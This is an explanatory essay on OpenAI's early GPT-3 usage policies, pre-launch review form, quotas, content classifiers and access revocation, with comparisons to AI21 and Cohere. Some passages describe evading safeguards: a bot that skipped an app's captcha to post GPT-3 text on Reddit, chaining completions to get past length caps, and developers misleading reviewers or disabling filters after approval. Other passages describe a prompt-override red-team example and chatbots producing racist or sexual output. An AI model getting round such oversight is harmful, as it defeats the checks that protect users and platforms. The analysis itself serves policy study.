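A writer named Philip Winston became suspicious because the account posted so quickly and the text reminded him of GPT-3. He shared his suspicion on a forum about the model, where another user noticed that the answers resembled those of Philosopher AI, a text generator built on GPT-3. One answer contained the stray label "Phil. AI:". The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the posts came from his product. Ayfer told Gizmodo that a user had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to skip its captcha,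 the test meant to keep automated programs out, and then built the bot. Ayfer fixed the fault and the long posts stopped.

The person behind the bot bypassed OpenAI's waitlist by using Ayfer's app. A strict limit on how much each user could generate might have helped, but a ban on tweet generators wouldn't have, since Philosopher AI was not a social media tool. Both outlets credit Reddit users with the discovery, and neither mentions OpenAI noticing anything unusual.

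The case is weaker evidence about influence operations than the headlines suggested. It shows that GPT-3 could pass for a person among people who weren't looking for a machine, and that some of them responded sincerely to an invented life story. But Gizmodo found many threads in which users called out the bot, neither outlet reported a political or commercial aim, and nobody measured whether any reader changed their mind.

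### Writing aids

It wasn't obvious which products counted as generators. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked about a tool like Grammarly, which suggests changes while people type. The developer understood that OpenAI prohibited tools that produced social media text ready to copy and paste. The argument for allowing a writing aid was that its users would have to supply the raw material, so they couldn't use it to produce endless misinformation. The thread ends with somebody agreeing, but without a clear ruling from OpenAI.

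That argument holds up better for volume than for variety. A user could write one false claim, ask for 50 rewordings, and post them from 50 fake accounts. A tool that returned one suggestion per sentence would be much less useful to that person. The amount of text a tool produces for each sentence entered is therefore probably a better test than who wrote the first draft.

OpenAI was more lenient with people who posted GPT-3's text themselves than with developers of social media applications. A 2022 version of its *Sharing & Publication Policy* generally allowed people to post their own completions on social media if they checked each one, attributed it to themselves or their company, and labeled it as AI-generated in a way that nobody could reasonably miss. Anyone building an application related to social media needed OpenAI's approval, but before getting it they could demonstrate the idea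 at a hackathon or to investors if they made clear that it wasn't yet approved for launch. This implies that OpenAI was willing to consider such applications by then.

### AI21's rule on automatic posting

In August 2021, the Israeli company AI21 Labs began offering Jurassic-1, a rival model that was slightly larger than GPT-3, at 178 billion parameters. AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, as it stood in August 2024, prohibited applications from automatically posting generated text to any public website or platform where more than 100 people might see it. A developer could build a Twitter bot only if a human checked each tweet before it went out.

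The two companies' rules would have led to different results for several ordinary products.

| Application | OpenAI in 2021 | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that drafts tweets for a person to post | No | Yes, if users know that a machine wrote the draft |
| Bot that tweets without a human check | No | No |
| Bot in a seven-person Slack channel | Only after review, because it would serve more than five people | Yes |
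| Customer service chatbot | Only after review | Yes, for any number of customers in one-to-one chats |

AI21's rule is easier to apply, because a developer knows whether a human approves each post and can estimate the size of an audience. It also lets bakers buy their captions. Requiring human approval doesn't limit volume very much, since a person who spends five seconds approving each tweet can publish 720 an hour. AI21's rule alone wouldn't stop a propagandist from doing this, although the company separately prohibited creating or spreading misinformation.

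AI21 Labs required no approval before launch from developers who followed its guidelines, but they had to write at least 60 characters of each prompt themselves. This rule was a milder response to the concern behind OpenAI's objection to Playground-like products. Once an application had more than 100 users a month, developers also had to let users report harmful text. At the launch of Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs capped how much text developers could generate in the open test version. Developers who expected heavy traffic needed a custom model, and AI21 Labs reviewed every request for one by hand, so a popular product would still have faced human review, but later than at OpenAI.

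Cohere, another company that sells access to language models, prohibited automated posting to social platforms regardless of audience size. Its *Usage Guidelines* also prohibited one person from using generated text under many seemingly independent identities. The second rule describes influence operations more precisely than a ban on tweet generators does, but a reviewer could hardly check compliance before a product launched.

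### Long articles and the cap on output

OpenAI was concerned about long text because people had written long misleading articles by hand in past influence operations. GPT-3 could plausibly take over that work, because human judges struggled to tell its news articles from real ones. OpenAI therefore set maximum lengths for generated text, but did not say what they were when it later described the policy.

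OpenAI also saw a problem with automated writing even when it contained nothing false. It said fully automated copywriting, for example, might be good for the people who use it but "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole". A company may benefit from publishing 1,000 mediocre articles to attract visitors from search engines, but everyone who searches then has to sort through them.

Users can get around a cap on the length of each completion by having GPT-3 continue its own text. If an application returned at most 200 tokens at a time, an article of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, would take five completions, with the article so far as the prompt for each new one. The prompts would total 2,000 tokens and the completions 1,000, so the article would cost 18 cents on Davinci instead of about 6 cents for a single long completion. An extra 12 cents and a minute of copying would not deter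 a propagandist. The cap would work better in an application that refused to continue its own output or counted each user's total.

Gizmodo reported that Philosopher AI had its own cap of six paragraphs per answer. The Reddit bot posted hundreds of answers within that limit. The cap's most visible effect was to help people identify the bot, because so many of its answers were six paragraphs long.

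OpenAI accepted long text when a named person took responsibility for it. Its sharing policy let authors publish books written partly with GPT-3 if they put their name on the book and explained in a foreword, or somewhere similar, what they and the model had each done. A named author has a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous user of an article generator. OpenAI also supplied a paragraph for authors to use, in which they took "ultimate responsibility" for the content.

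OpenAI then ran a pilot study with a small number of customers to learn how to allow long text safely. In a footnote to its March 2022 post on lessons learned, it reported that restricting output had "little effect on policy violations". It had come to believe that short content might be the greater risk, if people used it to amplify or increase engagement with misleading material. OpenAI had already simplified its rules on article writing that January.

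OpenAI's report that its own safety rule did little is more believable than a report of success would have been, and it fits with how easily users could get around a cap. For customers like those in the pilot, the restriction was probably a nuisance with little benefit.

However, OpenAI published no figures on how many customers took part, how much they generated or how many violations it found, and it did not say what it compared them with. If violations are rare, OpenAI may have found "little effect" only because the pilot was too small to detect one. For example, suppose a pilot produced 50,000 capped texts and 50,000 uncapped ones, and removing the cap doubled the violation rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. OpenAI would expect five violations in the first group and ten in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

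It is also unclear what OpenAI counted. In the same post, OpenAI described classifiers it had built to detect violations of its content policy, such as erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. These examples do not include disinformation, the original reason for the cap. A calm, well-written but false article about an election could pass checks for all five. If OpenAI relied on these classifiers, the pilot mostly measured whether long text was more often obscene or hateful, which there was little reason to expect.

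Even an accurate count would include a hateful sentence and a hateful 2,000-word essay as one violation each. OpenAI had also chosen the participants, who were presumably companies with an interest in behaving well while it watched. Their users' behavior is weak evidence of what a professional propagandist would do with the same tool.

The pilot also gives little support to the idea that short content is more dangerous. A study of long text could show that length was not the problem, but only a study of short posts could show their effects. If OpenAI's new belief was right, it had been stricter with the more dangerous content, since it banned tweet generators altogether and only capped the length of other text.

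### What OpenAI required of chatbots

A chatbot can harm its user even if nobody else reads the conversation. Jason Rohrer, a game designer who ran a chatbot on GPT-3, told the podcast DevNews that OpenAI had given him examples of what it feared. In one, a depressed person asks the chatbot whether to kill themselves and it encourages them. In another, someone who doesn't know how to vote asks the chatbot for advice and follows it. Rohrer thought the voting example was silly. It is silly for a single voter, but a popular chatbot with a slight bias could give the same advice to a great many people.

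In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer wrote that their team had built a general knowledge chatbot to play with. It gave very good answers to questions such as which places to visit in Hawaii. But when the team asked whether it was racist to use a particular racist word, the chatbot said no, and it gave the same answer to every variation they tried. The team had not turned on OpenAI's content filter. The developer concluded that such answers might be why OpenAI approved only certain categories of chatbot.

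Long conversations are also harder for a developer to control than single requests. GPT-3 has no memory, so the application has to send back the conversation so far with every new message. Suppose the developer's instructions take up 150 tokens and each exchange adds 60. After one exchange, the instructions are about 70% of the text GPT-3 is continuing. After 20 exchanges they are 11%, and the user has written much of the rest. Rohrer said the introductory paragraph almost swamped everything else at the beginning of a dialogue, but a chatbot that had started repeating itself was likely to continue because it was imitating its own earlier replies. The same tendency could keep a conversation going in a harmful direction.

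OpenAI responded mainly by limiting chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose", in line with its general preference for constrained applications over open-ended ones. Users of a parcel-tracking chatbot, for example, have little reason to bring up their health or politics, and its developer can test the likely questions and refuse the others. The developer of a chatbot meant to talk about anything has no basis for refusing a topic. OpenAI also barred certain topics outright, along with "non-platonic" (romantic or sexual) conversation.

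OpenAI's rule against passing the model off as human, which came up when Harish asked about naming GPT-3, applied to every kind of product but mattered most for chat. A person who knows that a machine is answering can discount its medical advice and won't imagine that it cares about them. But the rule covered only an application's "end user". Taken literally, it didn't protect the people the bot fooled on Reddit, because they only read its posts. The end user of Philosopher AI was the bot's operator, who knew that a machine was writing.

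AI21 openly accepted this limit. Its rule required disclosure to "the first human to view" the text, so a marketing tool had to tell its users that a machine had written the copy, but they could then present it as their own. OpenAI's sharing policy went further, at least for people who used GPT-3 directly, by requiring them to label what they posted.

Small private groups were less of a worry. A post in *Discord bot with OpenAI* describes a chatbot for Discord, a group chat service, that only hand-picked people on a private server could talk to. Its developer didn't think it wise to leave the bot "wide open in the wild". Under OpenAI's 2021 rules, the bot would still have needed approval as a live application once the group reached six people.

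### The dispute over game characters

The developer who called the chatbot rules arbitrary had asked what the danger was, and whether it was just that a chatbot might say something immoral and that this must never happen. Someone who apparently worked at OpenAI answered with the company's list of risks, from bad medical advice to incitement, and concluded that a chatbot built without regard to safety "can clearly be dangerous". They said the purpose requirement was there to reduce those risks.

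The developer who argued that a game character's false information affects nobody in the real world said the same of violence, because it stayed in the game and wasn't broadcast on social media. But OpenAI banned certain topics wherever the chatbot appeared. The developer also pointed out that nothing on the list explained the ban on non-platonic responses, and suspected that OpenAI only wanted to avoid bad publicity from "creepy" uses.

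Two examples support the objection about context. One of Rohrer's own characters was an evil AI that thought of humans as cockroaches standing in its way. A filter might well mark its lines as hateful, even though a player would recognise it as an ordinary villain. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, ran into this problem. Its *OpenAI and Filters* describes OpenAI's filters as too restrictive for the game because they excluded subjects common in adventure games, such as fantasy violence.

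But a game can also produce content its developer never intended. DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints a New York Times essay by the person who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021. It describes a prominent customer's role-playing game in which stories quickly turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Players started some of these fantasies and the AI started others. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes similar material in AI Dungeon. Its makers wanted looser rules, but they agreed with OpenAI that stories about the sexual exploitation of children had to be prohibited.

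Much depends on how a developer builds the character. An innkeeper might answer in at most two sentences, talk only about the village and its quests, and have every reply filtered. A player who asked about chest pains would then get a confused remark about ale instead of medical advice. The innkeeper has a clear purpose if entertainment counts as value to the user, and it is hard to say why it shouldn't. For more safety, the developer could generate the innkeeper's lines in advance and delete the bad ones, as OpenAI had suggested to the developer of the card game, but players could then no longer say whatever they liked and get a fitting answer.

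A game character can be hardly different from a general-purpose chatbot. A travelling companion, for example, might remember the evening's conversation, discuss any subject and tell the player how much it has missed them. A lonely player could take its affection or advice quite seriously. The fictional setting does little to prevent this, because the player is still having a real conversation.

The developer was therefore right that banning topics was too broad a rule, but wrong to think that a chatbot was safe because it was in a game. In its reply, OpenAI justified caution about chatbots in general but did not explain why the same topic should be banned for both the innkeeper and the companion, when it judged so many other applications case by case.

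Nobody from OpenAI responded in the thread to the charge about publicity. The product safety lead's essay gives a reason missing from the company's list of risks. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses because of "the intensity of users' emotional attachments to chatbots", which the team thought could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. It lacked the tools to manage such uses safely, so it decided they would have to wait. This reason supports a ban on romantic conversation better than a ban on erotic stories, because readers are less likely to become attached to stories.

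The essay dates from 2025 and defends a decision that its author helped to make. But it also sharply criticizes OpenAI, so its author had little reason to invent a flattering motive. Fear of bad publicity may well have played a part too, since conversations that hurt users can also embarrass the company. The usage policies that OpenAI put into force in November 2026 prohibit sexual roleplay involving minors but contain no general ban on romantic or erotic chat between adults and a machine.

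Rohrer's chatbot service, Project December, let users invent a personality in a few lines and have open-ended conversations with it. One man used it to recreate his dead fiancée. By Rohrer's account, the service had flown "under OpenAI's radar" until the company noticed it and told him to record and monitor conversations. He said he refused because he considered this a gross violation of users' privacy. On 1 September 2021, he posted the email in which OpenAI cut him off (Gadgets 360, 2021).

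## The go-live review, step by step

Suppose a developer got off the waitlist and built a tool that turned a sentence or two into a finished email. Up to five people could use the prototype without OpenAI's approval. Before a sixth could use it, the developer had to submit the tool for review and wait for a decision.

### What counted as going live

The limit of five people covered internal teams and outside beta testers as well as the general public. Tabarak, answering for OpenAI, wrote this on the company's forum in reply to a developer called Cents, who had asked about using the API to format documents, with no users interacting with it directly. The limit applied even to products that used only the API's search function, which finds relevant text but doesn't write any.

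Another developer in the thread planned to use GPT-3 only in the background. Their application would send it public comments, and GPT-3 would return the names of the musicians the comments were about. The server would then look up those names in its own database and tag each comment with any matches. Users might see the tags, but never text from GPT-3. Tabarak said this still counted as going live, because a live app was using the output.

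That was strict, since the most likely harm was a comment about one singer appearing under another's name. But output that nobody sees can do more damage in other products. An employer could score job applications with GPT-3 and show applicants only a rejection. If OpenAI had exempted background uses, developers who wanted to launch would have decided for themselves which were harmless.

People who used GPT-3 to write something of their own seem not to have needed the review. In *Who to contact for publishing?*, a user who had written a short film script partly with GPT-3 wanted OpenAI to check it before publication. Another user said the safety team had told them that only apps other people could use to generate content needed approval. Under that rule, a tool for six colleagues needed approval even though a film that thousands of people might watch did not. This makes sense if OpenAI cared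 mostly about who supplied the input. The scriptwriter could read every line before using it, but the developer of a tool can't know what its users will type. The musician tagger also processed text from strangers, although those people never saw GPT-3's reply.

According to Garg's *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, new features of an approved product also needed a review. If the email tool's developer later wanted it to summarise incoming messages, they would have to ask OpenAI for another review.

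### The five questions

In September 2020, OpenAI listed five questions it asked in these reviews: whether it currently supported the use case, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to address potential misuse, and who the end users were.

Of the five questions, only the one about supported uses has a yes-or-no answer, though OpenAI judged many uses case by case. The other four are matters of degree, and the answers affect one another. An email tool open to the public would attract scammers who wanted help with phishing messages. If the developer sold the same tool only to an insurance company for its support staff, it would be just as open-ended, but the company would know who was using it and could discipline anyone who abused it. OpenAI published no weights or pass mark for the questions, so its reviewers had to make these trade-offs themselves.

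### Filling in the form

Developers filled out an online form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. The surviving copy is a late one, with a notice at the top directing developers to the simplified App Review form, which replaced it in March 2022 according to OpenAI's changelog. The copy closely matches the form Tingiris described in August 2021, which asked for contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video of the app, and information about its use case and growth plans. The form therefore probably didn't change much in its last months, though OpenAI may have reworded individual questions.

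The form was long enough that both OpenAI and Tingiris advised developers to draft their answers in another document. It didn't save progress, so anyone who refreshed the page had to start again.

**Identity.** OpenAI asked for a name, the email address of the developer's API account, a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website. The email address let a reviewer connect the application to an account, and the profile and website could show whether the product fitted the developer's other work. If the email tool's developer said it was for law firms, for example, a reviewer could check whether they had any connection with law. Hobbyists and people who wanted to hide who they were could get past these questions fairly easily, because developers could enter "N/A" for the profile and website, and "Personal Usage" if they had no company.

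**Use case.** Developers had to say whether they had read the use case guidelines. They then described the application in five lines or fewer and picked the closest category. A reviewer could use these answers to find the relevant rules. A developer who could not explain the product in five lines might well have built something too open-ended.

**API features.** The developer also ticked the API features the application used, which differed in how much text they could generate. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes an "Answers" feature that searched documents supplied by the developer, added the relevant passages to the prompt and had GPT-3 write a reply. A "Classifications" feature found the examples closest to a new piece of text and used them to label it. Users can't easily get a phishing email out of a product that only labels customer complaints, though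 it may mislabel some. The email tool would need ordinary completions, so a reviewer would have to look more closely at what users could make it write.

**Video.** OpenAI asked for a recording of the application running, at most two minutes long for each feature. It had to show several inputs, including at least one that was "irrelevant or inappropriate". The email tool's developer might enter "Tell Sam that Friday's meeting is now at three", then ask for a poem or a threat against Sam. A reviewer would see whether the tool refused the second request, fulfilled it, or turned it into a polite email. This was the only part of the form where OpenAI explicitly asked developers to show how the product handled misuse.

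**Input and output limits.** The email tool might limit input to 300 characters, or about 75 tokens, and output to 150 tokens. If a product's features had different limits, the developer had to list each one. A reviewer could use these figures to estimate how much room users had for their own instructions and how much text they could get at once. Garg saw the input limit mainly as protection for the developer, who paid for every token and could lose a lot of money to an abusive user. Developers could set the output limit in each API request, but they had to enforce the input limit in their own software, which OpenAI did not run.

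**Sample prompts.** OpenAI asked developers for a few examples of their prompts, especially if they wanted more than the default token limits. A reviewer could use these to see what the application added to its users' text. If the email tool's template contained the instruction "Write a short, polite business email from these notes" and two examples, GPT-3 would have a fairly clear task. If the tool passed on only what the user had typed, users could give GPT-3 any prompt, as they could in the Playground.

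**Users.** Developers described their customers, such as large businesses, research labs or academics, and gave the terms of any free trial. The trial terms mattered because someone who can open unlimited free accounts can get around a per-account limit. Garg wrote that making an app paid was "better for approval". Payment makes abuse more expensive and often leaves a record of who paid, though neither would much affect a scammer with a stolen card.

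**Mitigations.** In the last substantial question, OpenAI asked what the developer was doing to reduce the risks. Its suggested answers included rate limits, content filtering, human review, monitoring and telling users that an AI had written the text. It also mentioned the handling of personal information, which the other questions largely missed. For example, an email tool might collect its users' confidential messages even if it never wrote anything offensive.

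Garg described many of the same measures as requirements for a product. He also listed user accounts, a button for reporting bad output, and monitoring that could detect a sudden increase in one user's requests or in the use of particular words. His guide therefore makes the form seem more like a checklist than the surviving copy does, since that copy lists what the answer "might include".

The form ended with questions that had little to do with safety, such as what was hardest about building the application and what features the developer would like. OpenAI was also using the review for some customer research.

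### Expected use and the quota

OpenAI also wanted to know how much the developer expected to use the API so that it could set a quota, a cap on the number of tokens the account could use.

Suppose that the email tool had 500 users, each of whom made 10 requests a day. An average request might take 200 tokens, of which 60 were the developer's template, 40 the user's notes and 100 the finished email. The daily total would be

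$$500 \times 10 \times 200 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

In a 30-day month, the tool would use 30 million tokens. At the form's prices, that would cost $1,800 on Davinci ($60 per million tokens) or $180 on Curie ($6 per million), which is $3.60 or 36 cents per user. A developer who planned to charge each user $3 a month would lose money on Davinci before paying for anything else.

Developers also paid for the template's tokens, which are easy to overlook in this calculation because they didn't count towards the input limit on the form. In this example, someone who counted only the users' notes and the emails would estimate 21 million tokens and run out of quota after three weeks.

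Developers paid only for the tokens they used, so requesting a large quota cost them nothing extra. If the email tool had a quota of 30 million tokens and used 15 million, the bill would be $900 on Davinci. But a larger quota was riskier for OpenAI, because anyone who took over the application could generate more text before reaching it.

A quota also doesn't divide the tokens among users. One person running an automated program could use all 30 million with 150,000 requests, leaving the other 499 users without service for the rest of the month. A limit of 50 requests a day for each user would prevent that by capping each person at about 300,000 tokens a month. But if all 500 users reached that limit every day, they would use 5 million tokens a day and exhaust the quota in six days. OpenAI therefore had good reason to ask about rate limits as well as expected use.

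The estimates also had a practical use. Tingiris says the approval process helped developers and OpenAI plan the resources an app would need at launch and as it grew. The email tool would have added little to OpenAI's load. It would have written about 375,000 words a day, while OpenAI said in March 2021 that its API was generating an average of 4.5 billion, about 12,000 times as many.

### Approval, more questions or a turndown

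Once the developer had submitted the form, OpenAI would approve the product, ask for more information or turn it down. It typically replied within two business days, according to the form. Tabarak told the developer of the musician tagger that the process was "pretty quick" and usually took one or two business days. Developers saw a confirmation page on the screen but got no confirmation email, and OpenAI advised them to check their spam folders before asking what had happened.

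OpenAI's reviewers could plausibly have met that target in the first year. About 300 applications were live by March 2021, or about 1.5 for each working day since the launch. Even if OpenAI turned down two products for each one it approved, its reviewers would have made only four or five decisions a day. But OpenAI published no figures for refusals or actual waiting times, and products that needed several rounds of questions would have taken longer.

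Some developers waited longer. One who had heard nothing after more than two days asked in *Haven't received an email regarding the result from the OpenAI app request form* whether this meant a refusal. Someone replied that it didn't, and that OpenAI always answered, whatever the result. In *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, another developer had waited nearly two months, but this was in late 2022, after OpenAI had stopped making developers wait for approval, and it may have stopped processing the old requests. A user in *New Open AI App Review Process*, also from late 2022, remembered "long delays" under the earlier system but didn't say how long. These posts give reason to doubt that everyone got an answer in two days, but they don't show that most people in 2021 waited much longer, because developers who got a quick answer had no reason to post about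 it.

A rejection wasn't necessarily final. The OpenAI employee who answered jkane said the company wanted to help people get approved and tried to give feedback even when it refused a request, so that the developer could change the product. Developers could also email OpenAI with questions or clarifications. Tingiris also wrote that OpenAI might require changes before it completed a review. For example, if a reviewer refused the email tool because anyone could use it anonymously, the developer might add accounts and a daily limit and apply again. Feedback was much less useful to someone whose product was on the list of disallowed uses.

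### The complaints about unpredictability

Developers complained more about not knowing what OpenAI would decide than about the form. Tingiris advised them to read the guidelines before spending much time on an app, but also said the only way to know whether OpenAI would allow it was to go through the review. Developers needed a working application to make the video, so any refusal came after they had done most of the work.

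A developer in *What are you building with GPT-3?* (2021), a thread on the website Indie Hackers, lost a product this way before reaching the review. The developer and a teammate were making a tool that wrote product descriptions in Polish, and people who saw an early version were impressed. When the app was about 80% ready, the developer read the safety guidelines more closely and found that its output was about four times as long as OpenAI allowed. Shortening the descriptions to fit the limit made them useless. The pair looked for another use for the tool but gave up, frustrated at depending so much on OpenAI.

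This developer admitted that they should have checked earlier. The case is a better argument against the length limit than against the review, since the rule was published and the developer understood it. But another user pointed out that many companies were already selling GPT-3 copywriting tools and asked how this one was different. The developer believed that once a product had been running for a while, its maker could ask OpenAI for longer output in return for more detailed usage data. If so, the published limit was partly a starting point for negotiation, but newcomers could not tell that from reading it.

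The staff's answers on the forum were friendly and often useful. The employee in jkane's thread said that a high-level summary of the system was enough, because OpenAI could ask for more. Another developer there wanted approval as soon as possible and hoped to improve some aspects of the product later, since customers might not want it. The developer asked whether the product had to meet every requirement in the questionnaire first. The employee replied that the questionnaire had no requirements, and that OpenAI used the answers to get an idea of the risks.

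That was true of the form but could easily have misled a developer, because OpenAI still required safety measures before launch and judged products against its use case guidelines. A developer who answered the question about mitigations with "none yet" would have filled in the form correctly but quite possibly failed the review. Whatever its status, Garg's list of what a product needed was probably the safer guide.

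Developers could ask OpenAI for advice before building anything. In the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, one developer was worried about fantasy violence in a storytelling app and didn't want to build it if OpenAI objected to the whole idea. They wrote to the company's general support address and reported that the staff were helping them. Asking early would have spared some developers a wasted project, but this developer had to find out for themselves how to do it, and posted the answer for others searching the forum. An informal opinion from support staff also wasn't the same as approval from a reviewer who had seen the product.

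Published examples of requests would also have made decisions more predictable. jkane asked for some, and another developer added that declined requests would be informative too, but nobody in the thread posted either kind. Companies may not have wanted competitors to read about their products, and a successful request could have shown less honest applicants what to write. jkane had also suggested that OpenAI invent a few examples, which would have avoided exposing real products. Tingiris's book included sample answers for his product, GPT Answers. These would have helped readers fill in the form, but developers mostly wanted to know about products that were harder to judge.

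Some uncertainty was unavoidable because OpenAI had little experience of how people would use GPT-3, and two products with the same description could carry very different risks. One of the developers who complained in jkane's thread still thought it was "a good thing" that OpenAI considered each use in context, but wanted to understand how it reasoned about unclear cases. OpenAI could have explained this by publishing a dozen anonymised decisions with reasons, without committing itself to the same result next time.

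The complaint about rules that changed during development is harder to answer. OpenAI logged four revisions of its guidelines between 26 February and 15 November 2021. The longest gap between revisions was less than five months, so a team that spent half of that year building a product would have faced at least one. Not every revision made approval harder. The August revision about code, for example, was irrelevant to an email tool. But a developer could not know whether the next change would help or hurt.

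In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, the team whose half-built application was no longer allowed got a reply that defended the rules but did not address their timing. OpenAI could have announced changes some weeks ahead, or reviewed products under the rules in force when their developers first described them. It would have needed exceptions for serious new dangers, and could not reasonably have promised to approve anything a developer had started. Still, sudden changes mostly hurt developers who had read the rules and tried to follow them.

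### What reviewers could not see

Reviewers judged a video the developer had recorded and answers the developer had written. The developer also chose which inappropriate input to show in the video, and would naturally pick one that the application handled well. A scammer could mislead reviewers without lying much, by submitting a genuine email tool with a working content filter, describing ordinary business customers, and not mentioning the people who would actually use it.

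Honest developers could also miss problems, because a short video contains so few examples. Suppose that the email tool wrote something harmful once in every 1,000 requests. A two-minute video might show six requests, and the chance of at least one harmful email among them would be

$$1 - 0.999^{6} \approx 0.6\%.$$

At 5,000 requests a day, the live product would produce about five harmful emails daily. A reviewer could learn from the video whether the tool had a filter and roughly how it worked, but almost nothing about rare failures.

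OpenAI said in March 2021 that it also "red teamed" applications, meaning that people deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses. This would have partly corrected for a flattering video. OpenAI didn't say how many applications it tested this way, or whether it did so before approving them. Five minutes of hostile questions from an outsider might have revealed more about the email tool than the rest of the form, but would have required access to the product and more of a reviewer's time.

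Another weakness was that developers could list only the risks they foresaw, and the reviewers judging their answers had little more experience with GPT-3 than they did. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. A reviewer in 2020 could have asked good questions about disinformation and still missed what people would actually do with the product.

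The application could also change after the decision. Garg compared the process to Apple's approval of apps for its App Store, except that OpenAI didn't host the products it approved. The email tool would run on its developer's servers, and OpenAI had no copy of its code. The developer could record the video with the content filter on, then turn the filter off the day after approval.

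## Controls after approval and what they caught

Approved developers in effect had to keep running the safeguards they had described on the form, because OpenAI could cut off an application whose guardrails were too weak. Those safeguards ran inside the developers' software, where OpenAI could not see them, so OpenAI also ran its own controls.

### Safeguards in the developer's hands

The safety measures OpenAI required, such as rate limits, user verification and human review, varied by developer. According to documentation quoted in *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation, but only with "extremely strong controls", such as a reliable way to keep the bot to a few named topics. Even Tingiris, whose app only gave answers from a file, considered changes based on OpenAI's safety advice to improve his chances of approval.

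Rate limits restrict volume, which a reviewer can't judge from a two-minute video. One polite message from the email tool asking somebody to confirm their bank details may be legitimate, but a customer who requests 3,000 of them in an afternoon is almost certainly misusing the tool. With a limit of 50 requests a day, that customer would need two months to make the same number of requests.

Developers had a financial reason to leave rate limits on after approval. OpenAI observed in 2022 that limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their expenses. Developers had no such reason to want content restrictions, which annoyed paying users. Headlime, a copywriting tool built on GPT-3, told its customers that because of OpenAI it had to block certain words, sometimes including normal ones like "spicy", and couldn't generate text in larger batches. OpenAI's own filter was a classifier,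 not a list of words, so Headlime may well have drawn up the list itself as a precaution.

User verification mattered because a reviewer knew which customers the developer expected, but not who would actually use the application. The 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users generally register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account. It adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

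Human review catches failures too rare to show up in a video. A person reading every draft from the email tool could delete the rare harmful one, if they recognised it as harmful. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an application that summarises notes, where the person checking the summary should have easy access to the original notes because a summary can read well and still be wrong.

Human review was also the safeguard OpenAI was least able to check, because a request for an email looks the same on its servers whether an employee reads the result first or the software sends it straight to a customer.

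### What OpenAI could check for itself

OpenAI enforced the quota on its own servers, so developers could not switch it off. A developer whose product outgrew its quota had to ask for more, which gave OpenAI another chance to review the product. OpenAI listed quotas among the ways it tried to "keep a pulse on usage". If the email tool was supposed to use 30 million tokens a month and used them all in a week, OpenAI had a reason to ask why. Quotas would not have helped OpenAI notice a scammer who stayed within the limit.

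OpenAI also needed to tell an application's users apart, because their requests all arrived under the developer's account. Suppose 40 of the email tool's 5,000 daily requests are for phishing emails. If OpenAI can't distinguish the users, it can't tell whether 40 people each made one request or one person is running a fraud, and it can act only against the developer.

An end-user ID, a code that the developer attaches to each request, solves this problem. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, which uses the current name for these codes, advises developers to hash each username or email address. Hashing always turns the same name into the same string of characters, but the string is hard to turn back into the name. OpenAI could then see that all 40 requests carried the same string, without learning whose it was, and tell the developer, who could block that customer.

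End-user IDs work only with honest developers, since a developer running the fraud could attach a new ID to every request. It isn't clear when OpenAI began requiring the IDs. The review form it used until March 2022 had no question about them. On a registration form from late 2022, OpenAI allowed developers to launch without waiting for its answer if they followed its policies and sent end-user IDs. By 2026 it only recommended the IDs.

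Monitoring was supposed to catch problems that reviewers could not foresee, including changes that developers made after approval. OpenAI could not read everything its models produced. In March 2021 they were generating 4.5 billion words a day, or 60 million completions if the average completion had 75 words. Reading 1% of them would have taken 600 people, each reading 1,000 completions a day. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, recalls in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company had about 180 employees when he joined in December 2020.

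OpenAI therefore had to use software to select what people reviewed, and the software made many mistakes. Adler remembers the early content filter as "really, really inaccurate", though it was the best OpenAI had. He found that he could improve it by adjusting the confidence threshold for flagging text. This made OpenAI's policies easier to enforce and spared customers some of the false alarms, but he had few engineers to help with this work.

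The best description of the software dates from slightly later. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a new classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team took random texts from the company's real traffic, masked personal information, and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier. People then labelled a selection that included texts scored as harmful and texts with uncertain scores. The team trained the next version on those labels and repeated the process.

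They had to search this way because most harmful content was rare. In a random sample, people labelled only 0.09% of texts as self-harm. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of such texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million texts, it would find 810 of the 900 real cases and raise 9,991 false alarms, so

$$\frac{810}{810 + 9{,}991} \approx 7.5\%$$

of its flags would be right. If OpenAI had cut off developers automatically on that evidence, it would have punished mostly innocent people.

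Markov and colleagues also report that an earlier version of the classifier labeled the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It handled typos and deliberate misspellings poorly, and the team had not rigorously tested it on languages other than English.

OpenAI's own red-teaming could reveal problems that a flattering video had hidden. If the testers attacked a live product, they could also check whether it still behaved as it had at the review. OpenAI published no results from these tests. In its 2026 guide, OpenAI recommends that developers attack their own products, for example by telling the application to ignore its previous instructions and do something else.

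### Cutting off access

Every request to the API includes a key, a password-like string of characters that identifies the account. When OpenAI revokes the key, the next request fails, and the part of the product that depends on GPT-3 stops working for all its users.

By September 2020, OpenAI could end a developer's access for any use that caused, or was intended to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm, including intentional deception. It could also end access for weak guardrails, so a developer who meant no harm could lose access because of what customers did.

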